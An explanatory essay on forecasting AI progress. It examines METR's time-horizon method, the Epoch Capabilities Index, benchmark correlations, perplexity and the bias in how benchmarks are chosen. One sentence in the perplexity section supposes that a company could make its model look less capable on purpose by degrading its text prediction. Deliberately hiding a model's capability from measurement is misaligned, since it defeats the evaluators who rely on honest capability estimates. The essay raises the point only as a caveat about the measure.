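Errors in task-length estimates are more serious when they differ between short and long tasks, because they then change the slope of the trend. Suppose the best system's true horizon grows from 10 minutes to 40 minutes in a year, which is two doublings. If estimators put the 10-minute tasks at 2.5 minutes but get the 40-minute tasks right, the horizon seems to grow from 2.5 to 40 minutes. That is four doublings, so the estimated doubling time is three months instead of six.

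Something like this may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems from public software projects. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on it, against 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The times for SWE-bench Verified were estimates of how long someone familiar with the project would need, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that such estimates understate the time a contractor would take, especially for the easier problems. ErnestScribbler raises the opposite possibility for METR's tasks. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and true progress would be faster than the chart indicates. METR has not released the data on who did which task that would be needed to test this.

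### Does success fall as human time rises?

Using human working time to measure difficulty assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for machines. This holds for METR's tasks as a whole. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all the models they tested and compared it with the logarithm of human time. Success fell steadily as tasks got longer, and a straight line accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates.

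Longer tasks are plausibly harder for models because they usually have more steps, which means more chances to make mistakes and more need to notice them and recover. Kwa and colleagues read through 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 and found that in 12 of them the model had kept repeating an action that did not work. The same was true of only 2 of 32 failures by o1, a stronger model from a year later. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because o1's failures came on harder tasks, but it fits the idea that long tasks used to be hard partly because models got stuck.

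The high overall correlation somewhat overstates how well human working time predicts machine difficulty, though, because METR's tasks range from about a second to 30 hours, a ratio of around 100,000 to 1. We would expect picking out a shell script to be easier for a machine than a research project. A measure can distinguish such extremes and still predict poorly within a narrower range, just as age predicts height very well among people aged 0 to 40 but hardly at all among people aged 25 to 40.

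Evidence from other kinds of tasks is mixed. A study called BRIDGE found that machine difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, as METR's formula assumes. But Nguyen and Fithian point to two cases where the relationship was weak. When METR tried its method on questions about videos, human time had little correlation with success. In a 2026 study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks, Mertens and colleagues also found that human time predicted AI success poorly. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

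Labels other than human time could also serve. The general method is to estimate how hard tasks are for machines, see how that difficulty varies with some feature people can record in advance, and express each system's ability in units of that feature. Price would be a natural choice. SWE-Lancer, for instance, is a benchmark of 1,400 freelance programming jobs for which clients paid more than $1 million in total. But fees also depend on urgency and bargaining, so a forecaster would need to check that better-paid jobs are harder for machines before measuring AI progress in dollars. Nguyen and Fithian think the best label for robots may also be something other than time.

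### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer, and that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of machine difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian tested the second assumption on METR's results for 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line relating human time to machine difficulty with a smooth curve that never goes down, and estimated its shape from the data.

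The curve was nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people 20 minutes is, on average, barely harder for a machine than one that takes them 3 minutes.

To check that the bend was more than an accident of the data, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups, keeping similar tasks together. They fitted the curve to four groups, used it to predict results in the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The bent curve predicted better than the straight line on all twelve measures they used. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the difference was too small to be sure of.

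Because of the flat stretch, a doubling of the horizon can reflect either a small or a large improvement in ability. Suppose that, on the Rasch scale, 3-minute tasks have a difficulty of 0, 30-minute tasks 0.3 and 5-hour tasks 2.6. (These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Nguyen and Fithian found.) A system with an ability of 0 has a horizon of 3 minutes. An improvement of 0.3 raises its horizon tenfold, to 30 minutes, but raises its chance of solving a 3-minute task only from 50% to 57%, which users would barely notice. The next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, requires an improvement of 2.3 and raises the system's chance of solving a 30-minute task from 50% to 91%.

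On METR's chart those two jumps have the same height. If ability grew at a constant rate, the second would take nearly eight times as long as the first. A forecaster who measured progress during only one jump would therefore misjudge the speed of the other, for example by expecting the second far too soon.

This affects estimates for earlier systems more than for current ones. Most of the systems in the flat stretch were from the GPT-4 generation, and current systems have horizons far beyond 30 minutes. For the strongest systems in the data, the straight line and the bent curve gave almost the same estimates.

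Nguyen and Fithian's model also estimates an ability for each system, on the same kind of scale as the Rasch model. After they stretched and shifted that scale to fit METR's, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly ($R^2$ = 0.996). Their own corrected horizons matched less well. METR's straight-line method thus seems to measure general ability on these tasks and then express it in hours. Those hours are close to correct where the relationship is a straight line, but misleading where it isn't. Errors in the hours hardly matter for judging whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, but they make the chart a less reliable guide to what a system with a one-month horizon could do.

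### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

Even where the average relationship is a straight line, tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in how hard they are for machines. Some of this variation has recognisable causes, but much of the rest remains unexplained. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work, and found that among tasks of equal length the models did worse on the messier ones.

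GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 solved about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of success was therefore not roughly even on every task close to its horizon.

If each of six attempts at a task had an even chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have a unanimous result, rather than the two thirds observed. Trying again makes sense for a user when each attempt has an even chance, but it wastes money on the third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

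The spread in difficulty among tasks of the same length also makes progress harder to see. Suppose a system has ability 0 and every two-hour task has difficulty 0. The system solves half of the tasks, and if its ability rises to 1, it solves 73%. Now suppose half the two-hour tasks have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty +3. The system again solves half on average, 95% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. If its ability rises to 1, it solves 98% and 12%, for an average of 55%. The same gain in ability raises the average by 23 points in the first case and 5 in the second. A wide spread of difficulty at each length therefore flattens the success curve, as a low $\beta$ does.

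Tasks that are hard for one AI system tend to be hard for others. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete. Some of that correlation arises because all the models did better on short tasks. But it also means that item response theory can recover a common order of machine difficulty even where human working time does not predict it.

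### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes, nearly twelve doublings. Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3 lay above the long-run trend line by more than chance would easily explain, and suggested that progress had sped up in 2024.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has a larger set of tasks, and used it to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated from the new figures that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

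By then the benchmark was starting to run out of tasks hard enough for the best systems. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that is a range from about four months of progress below the central estimate to about nine months above it.

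The interval is so wide because METR had few long tasks. The 50% horizon is the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time, so estimating it requires many tasks on both sides of that length, including enough that the model fails. METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and 4 reliably. With so few tasks, one or two lucky successes or faulty tasks can shift the success curve a long way. The human times for the longest tasks were also more often guesses than those for shorter tasks.

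When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon had been partly a response to saturation, since a benchmark with tasks of every length should last longer than one with tasks of similar difficulty. METR's task set did last longer, but it was now close to saturated too.

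METR responded with a new set that includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original. It published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the results, partly from a report by the news site The Information. Recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months. The update also found that the models still did worse than people on work that requires judgment.

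| System | When METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (released in 2019) | March 2025 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

These figures come from different versions of the task set, so small differences between them mean little, but they are good enough for a rough check of the doubling time. Assuming a 40-hour working week, the figure doubled three times in the roughly eleven months between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, or once every three and a half to four months. That is close to the reported rate and about twice as fast as the trend in the original paper.

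There is no sign yet of the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* expected in 2026 or 2027. The post argued that part of the acceleration came from a rapid shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of total computing power, that share cannot keep growing as fast. The argument is reasonable, and the November figure does not refute it because 2027 has not begun.

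The newest part of the line is harder to assess. The longer tasks fixed the shortage of failures, but their times depend more on estimates, because hiring several experts to spend weeks on each of dozens of tasks is expensive. If the estimates were all wrong by the same factor, the slope of the line through the new tasks would not change. But where the older part of the chart rests on timed attempts and the newer part on estimates, any consistent error in the estimates would make progress look faster or slower than it was. People commonly underestimate how long big projects take. If METR's estimators did so too, the true horizons are longer than the published ones.

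### Tasks too long for one person

Cotra also questions whether human working time is still a meaningful measure of difficulty for tasks longer than a few weeks. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. But a team can divide a month's project into parts, and will probably finish sooner if it does. Projects that would take one person years are nearly always collections of smaller jobs.

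METR's rules do not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A task counts as long only if its parts depend on each other. Cotra worries that few real tasks longer than a month meet this condition. A mathematician's year of work on one conjecture may be an exception.

If most long projects consist of shorter tasks, length may stop predicting machine difficulty. When a project has ten parts that all have to work, a system that gets each part right 90% of the time completes the whole project only 35% of the time, so length still adds difficulty. But if the system can test each part and repair it until it is right 99% of the time, it completes the project 90% of the time, and the whole project is only slightly harder than a single part. Cotra suggests that AI systems able to do 80-hour tasks consistently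 might then make steady progress on projects of any size, with some systems managing others and assigning them work.

She doubts that this will fully work. Dividing a project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole is difficult, and she guesses that dividing a six-month project this way might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed instead measuring the difficulty of long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that a hundred people could finish in a week would then count as a week-long task, even if it involved two years of work in total. But no forecaster has a long record of such team times to extend.

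Nguyen and Fithian give a similar warning on statistical grounds. The nearly straight relationship between human time and machine difficulty may not continue beyond the task lengths METR has tested. It could flatten again, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, and a modest gain in ability would then raise horizons from days to months. It could also become steeper, and horizons would then stall while ability kept growing. METR's straight-line fit would not show either change, but a plot of machine difficulty against human time, like the one that exposed the first flat stretch, would show both. Forecasters who extend the trend to horizons of months or years are assuming that the relationship holds at lengths where nobody has been able to check it.

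### What an average order is enough for

On METR's tasks, AI systems do worse on average as the time humans need increases, but human time doesn't reliably show which of two tasks will be harder for a system. The average relationship is enough to predict totals. If a company has a thousand software tasks similar to METR's, each about as long as a system's horizon, it can expect the system to complete roughly half of them, even if it can't predict which ones. The doubling time is more reliable than any particular horizon, because many errors that would make a horizon wrong have little effect on the doubling time.

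Inferences about single tasks are much weaker, as GPT-5's record shows. A system with a one-week horizon may not be able to do everything a person can do in a week, or even in an hour.

The formula will give a figure for very high reliability whether or not the data support one. Suppose a forecaster wants a system that completes 99% of eight-hour tasks. If $\beta$ is 1, the system's 50% horizon has to be 99 times as long, or 792 hours. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, that would take about 16 months. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the required horizon is 99 × 99 × 8 hours, or more than 78,000 hours, which would take more than three years. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because a few broken tasks could ruin them. If faults made 2% of the tasks impossible, no system could reach 99%. No finite horizon gives a 100% chance of success at any task length, so the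 formula cannot give a date for meeting a standard that allows no exceptions.

An average order of difficulty also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a system always solves two-hour debugging tasks and always fails two-hour security tasks. On a test with equal numbers of each, its success rate at two hours is 50%. If the next version of the test has four debugging tasks for every security task, the rate rises to 80% and the measured time horizon becomes much longer, although the system is the same. Human time cannot correct for this, because both kinds of task take people two hours.

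## Combining many benchmarks into one ability score

If tasks that take people equally long differ greatly in difficulty for machines, a forecaster can estimate difficulty from machines' results instead of human completion times. An ability score is a single number for a system's general capability, estimated this way from many benchmarks. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes and updates as new results come in.

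### Joining tests that no one system has taken

The index uses the model of Ho and colleagues, which predicts the score of system $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

As before, $C_m$ is the system's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise once systems reach that difficulty.

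On a benchmark with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2.65, a system with a capability of 2.65 scores 50%. The best systems gained about 0.55 units a year, so if this system is the best now, the best one a year later has a capability of about 3.20. Multiplying the gain of 0.55 by the slope gives 1.1, and $\sigma(1.1)$ is about 75%. After another year the score is about 90%. On a benchmark of the same difficulty with a slope of 4, the score would reach 90% in the first year.

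The method can compare systems that have never taken the same test, as long as other systems' scores link their tests. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 2, and one system scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. Its capability is then one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are two units apart in difficulty. If an old system scored 50% on the easy benchmark and a new system scored 50% on the hard one, the new system is two units more capable. At 0.55 units a year, that is between three and four years of progress.

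Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts these values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A mild penalty discourages extreme values.

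Many sets of numbers would fit equally well, because adding 5 to every capability and difficulty, or halving them all and doubling the slopes, changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of one older benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1.

The fit uses neither release dates nor human working times. Unlike ordinary item response theory, the method uses a benchmark's average score instead of the result on each question, because question-level results are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would make it count about twice as much without adding new information.

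### From capability back to hours

A capability of 2.65 means little to most readers, so Ho and colleagues looked for a link to METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the systems that had both, and tested it on the rest. The correlation was strong, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 (a value of 1 would mean perfect prediction). In minutes, the line is

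$$\text{time horizon}=e^{3.69\,C-4.58}$$

This gives 108 minutes for o3, which has a capability of 2.51, and METR measured 110 minutes. It gives about three hours for GPT-5, somewhat more than METR's measurement of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

Single benchmarks mostly did worse. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons worse than guessing the average horizon, even though it consists of software tasks, like most of METR's set. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a measured horizon, and high correlations are easy to get with so few models.

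Human times did not influence the capability estimates, so the agreement between capability and time horizon supports the idea that tasks which take people longer are harder for machines on average. But the support is weaker than it looks from the 0.85, because newer systems do better on nearly everything. Two measures of AI progress will therefore correlate even if they have little in common except rising over time.

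Ho and colleagues used the same formula to convert their capability forecast for October 2028, about 4.4, into a horizon of 17 weeks of working time, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks of work around the clock, and neither matches 17 weeks. Such gaps arise easily because the formula is exponential, and an extra tenth of a unit of capability lengthens the horizon by 45%. The conversion also relies on a link between capability and horizon that nobody had tested on horizons longer than a few hours. The capability forecast is more solid, but Ho and colleagues call even that naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Slower growth in computing power could slow the trend, and AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it.

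### The index in 2026

Epoch AI has since changed the scale and the fitting method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, now scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5 scores 150. They were 0.84 apart in the original units, so the old trend of 0.55 units a year corresponds to roughly 13 points a year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability instead of one best value. The index drew on 41 benchmarks in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

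| System | Release | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 153–157 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 159–165 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |

Using data up to September 1, 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Among earlier models, the best score rose by 6 points a year.

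No model released between mid-June and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, but two-month gaps between records are not unusual. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 169 in early December 2026, with a 90% interval from 165 to 175 for the next record-setting model. The data don't include GPT-6 Astra, so we can't use them to tell whether the autumn's models follow the trend.

The same growth in capability can raise scores on different benchmarks at very different speeds. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same estimated difficulty as the ARC-AGI puzzles, 145.4, but its slope is 0.08, compared with 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model needs to gain about 35 points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. Someone who watched only ARC-AGI might mistake the benchmark's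 steep slope for a sudden jump in AI capability.

It is unclear whether progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. But their test also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is stronger evidence. It fitted eight possible curves to early data and checked how well each predicted later data. For three of four measures (the index itself, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a combined mathematics score), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the rest. In those fits, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well.

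The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts per problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused training on these conditions. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change. Still, the three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers automatically, so they don't establish that progress sped up equally elsewhere.

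### One ability or many?

An ability score is useful only if systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they do. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and only slightly lower, 0.68, for pairs from different categories.

Principal component analysis gives a similar answer. It finds weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first sum captured about half the variation and gave every listed benchmark a similar positive weight. Many models had not been tested on every benchmark, so the analysis estimated missing scores from similar cases, which may have somewhat exaggerated the common pattern.

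Some of the correlation also comes from comparing models of very different ages. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. If a company had one team improving its models' mathematics and another improving their vision, and both succeeded every year, the two scores would correlate almost perfectly across five years of models, even if neither team learned anything from the other. A fairer test would compare models released within a few months of each other.

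Little variation remains after the common factor, but it has a recognisable pattern. The second component in Epoch AI's analysis had positive weights for benchmarks of computer use and office work, and negative weights for benchmarks of video, physical reasoning from images, and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because four of the five highest-scoring models on it were versions of Claude Sonnet and the fifth was Claude Opus 4. The component was statistically borderline, barely larger than random data would produce.

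Other results show the same pattern. The model of Ho and colleagues predicted scores well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores (an average $R^2$ of 0.81), but it made systematic errors on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. In May 2026, Alexander Barry of Epoch AI found that Claude models still did better in software than their general scores implied. Their deficit in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

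Researchers have not settled how many factors explain models' benchmark scores. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two analyses from 2023: Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found one. The number depends on which models and tests an analyst includes, so more data of the same kind is unlikely to produce one correct answer.

The cause of the common factor matters more to a forecaster than its size. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which would produce nearly the same benchmark data. In a "deep" world, performance on very different tasks depends on a single underlying ability, so developers who raise it improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each skill separately, and scores rise together because customers want all the skills and developers have the resources to work on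 them.

The two worlds imply very different forecasts for tasks outside the benchmarks. In the deep world, a rising index is good evidence that systems are also improving at untested tasks. In the contingent world, it is evidence only about skills that developers have worked to improve, and a neglected skill could stay poor for years.

There are historical examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early language models learned from ordinary web text and soon outperformed specialised programs at many language tasks. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's investment in coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. WeirdML's steady line also fits that view if Epoch AI's explanation for it is right. Developers' large spending on training data for particular industries may be better evidence, although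 such training could also improve other skills.

A direct test would check whether the index predicts models' scores on a new benchmark of an unusual skill. It is hard to find a skill that is unusual for the models, because outsiders rarely know what developers trained them on.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose systems P and Q take a mathematics benchmark and a vision benchmark, each with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. P has a capability of 2 in both subjects, while Q has a capability of 4 in mathematics and 0 in vision. Both systems average 50%, so fitting a single capability to each system gives both a 2.

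| | One-number prediction | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics benchmark | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| Vision benchmark | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| New mathematics benchmark, difficulty 4 | 12% | 12% | 50% |
| Job that needs both original skills | 25% | 25% | 11% |

The last row assumes that the job requires one success of each kind and that the two are independent. The single score predicts P correctly in every row but is wrong about Q in all of them. It underestimates Q on hard mathematics and overestimates it on any job that combines Q's strength with its weakness.

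The difference remains after uniform progress. If both systems gain one unit in both subjects, P completes 53% of the combined jobs and Q completes 26%. Q's extra mathematical ability hardly helps, because its vision limits how many jobs it can complete.

The problem is easy to detect in this example because P and Q are uneven in different ways. A weakness that all AI systems share is much harder to detect. If every model is poor at vision, the fit assigns vision benchmarks a high difficulty, and one number then predicts all the scores very well. Many of those tasks are easy for people, but the data include only AI systems. If people were added as test-takers, they would do well on some tasks rated hard and badly on some rated easy, and no single ability score could fit their results. A strong common factor among AI systems can therefore exist even when their abilities are very uneven by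 human standards.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics and software. Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates a model's capability using only the benchmarks in one subject. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. These scores can show sudden jumps, or one company's models catching up with another's. But forecasters cannot use them to tell whether models are improving faster in mathematics than in software over the long run, because Epoch AI rescales every subject to grow at the same overall pace as the general index.

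### Estimating a profile

Another approach describes both tasks and systems in terms of several mental capacities. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) began with 18 capacities, such as working memory and planning. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated how much of each capacity every test item demands, from 0 (none) to 5 (very much). Their ratings for two capacities disagreed so much that the researchers dropped both. They merged the other 16 into eight groups, because items that demand one capacity often demand several others too. The final set had 19,535 items.

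A statistical model then uses a system's passes and failures to estimate its level in each group. For each item, the model subtracts each demand from the system's level to get a margin, then combines the margins into a chance of success. That chance depends heavily on how the model combines the margins. Suppose an item makes two demands, and a system exceeds one by 2 and falls short of the other by 2. If strengths make up for weaknesses, the model averages the margins to 0 and gives the system an even chance. If the weakest capacity decides the outcome, the model uses the margin of −2 and gives the system a 12% chance. Prunty and colleagues use a formula that can be set anywhere between these extremes, and they chose the setting by checking how well the formula recovered the known abilities of simulated systems.

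They profiled six AI systems and found larger differences between capacities than between model families. The systems were uneven in broadly similar ways, and this is the situation in which a single score appears to fit well but hides the most variation between capacities.

The profiles also have weaknesses. No item reached level 5 in any group and few reached level 4, so the test can't establish where a very strong system would start to fail. For language, 97% of the items were at levels 1 and 2. The two capacities that dropped out, controlling attention and impulses and remembering to do something later, both seem important for long jobs. Human difficulty also influences the ratings, because the researchers designed the levels with a rough idea of how many adults could meet each one, though the calculation needs only the levels' order and spacing.

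A profile gives a forecaster eight trend lines instead of one. Six systems from one study are far too few to fit any of them, but having eight would be an advantage if each line had enough history.

### A scale without a natural unit

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics of such scales object that benchmark scores can show that one model is more capable than another, but not by how much, so statements such as "progress is linear" or "progress is accelerating" may result from the formula.

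The objection is mathematically sound. Define a new capability $c=e^C$ and a new difficulty $d=e^D$. The model of Ho and colleagues then becomes

$$\text{score}=\frac{c^{\alpha}}{c^{\alpha}+d^{\alpha}}$$

and it predicts exactly the same scores as before. On the old scale, the best system rises from 2.65 to 3.20 to 3.75 in two years, gaining 0.55 each time. On the new one, it rises from 14.2 to 24.5 to 42.5, so the gain in the second year is much larger than in the first. No benchmark result could show which scale is right.

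A steady rise in earthquake magnitude is an exponential rise in the energy released. Both descriptions are correct, and seismologists can choose the one they need because energy has an independent meaning in physics, which machine capability does not yet have.

Each extra point on the original scale multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount within a benchmark, but that amount depends on the benchmark's slope. Ten points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. The multiplier would work as a unit for the scale if all benchmarks had the same slope.

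Many forecasts don't need a unit of ability, because the units cancel out when a forecaster extends the trend and converts the result back into a benchmark score. If the forecaster redraws the same curve on an exponential scale, it will still pass 90% on a given benchmark on the same day. The choice of scale does affect which curve looks natural to extend, but later results can test that choice.

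The evidence for an acceleration in 2024 also partly withstands the objection. A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, but a sharp bend at one date requires the scale to stretch suddenly at the level systems had reached by then. On METR's tasks, the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes would have made horizons grow unusually fast while systems passed through it, even if ability rose steadily. Growth should then have slowed past 30 minutes, but horizons have kept doubling quickly up to a working week. For the index, a change in the kinds of benchmark used around 2024 could have had a similar effect.

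So the change in 2024 was probably real, but "twice as fast" describes progress on one particular scale. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. When it launched the index, for example, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so linear growth in points meant exponential growth in hours.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

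A forecaster could also set benchmark scores aside and use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text in small pieces called tokens, and for each one they assign a probability to every possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, its perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

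A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

This measure of text prediction is attractive as a yardstick because it has a clear mathematical meaning, doesn't depend on anyone's choice of exam questions, and still shows small improvements long after a multiple-choice test is saturated. However, it is unclear whether a fall from 4 to 3 is a large or small gain in the ability to run a company or prove a theorem, just as it is unclear what a gain of ten index points means.

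Perplexity also misses much of what makes models capable. In a long proof, most tokens are routine, and one false step that ruins the argument barely changes the average over all tokens.

Perplexity would also be easy to game. A company that wanted its model to look less capable could let it become worse at predicting ordinary text while keeping its skill at useful work. Even without gaming, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, and a trend line in perplexity would not show that gain.

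## How the choice of benchmarks bends the trend

An ability score describes only benchmark tasks, and benchmark builders do not choose those tasks at random from everything people do. Some choose tasks that machines will probably master soon, which makes progress look faster than it is across all human work. Others choose tasks that people find easy but machines fail, which makes machines look further behind than they are.

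### Tasks within reach and easy to grade

Nine months after METR published its time-horizon paper, one of the main authors wrote that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one or two years. They do this because a test that every system will fail for a decade is expensive to build and gives no information in the meantime.

Suppose there are 100 tasks and machines will master five of them a year for the next twenty years. If a builder makes a benchmark from the ten tasks that machines will master in the first two years, the benchmark score will go from 0% to 100% in that time, while the score on all 100 tasks will go from 0% to 10%. An ability score avoids part of this error, but it can't measure progress on tasks that no benchmark contains.

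*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of work benchmarks leave out. The researchers collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that act in an environment, such as a web browser, over many steps), containing 72,342 tasks, and had a language model match a large sample of the tasks to occupations in an American government database. The tasks clustered heavily in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American jobs. Management accounted for only 1.4% of the matched examples and legal work for 0.3%. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, so a lack of computers in those jobs can't explain the gap. They attribute it to benchmark builders favouring work that is convenient to test because they can specify it in a short instruction and check it automatically.

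Lee (2026) similarly notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In a real workplace, it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the work was good.

The METR author points out that any task a program can grade can also become a training environment, so developers can train on tasks much like the ones testers use. To avoid overestimating real-world performance at all, testers would have to write gradable tasks that are more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard.

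### Two growth rates and one trend line

Suppose that AI time horizons start at one hour for all abilities, then double every 4 months for abilities that are graded automatically and every 12 months for the rest.

| Time from now | Gradable abilities | Other abilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 hours | 2 hours | 4 |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 4 hours | 16 |
| 4 years | 4,096 hours | 16 hours | 256 |
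| 6 years | 262,144 hours | 64 hours | 4,096 |

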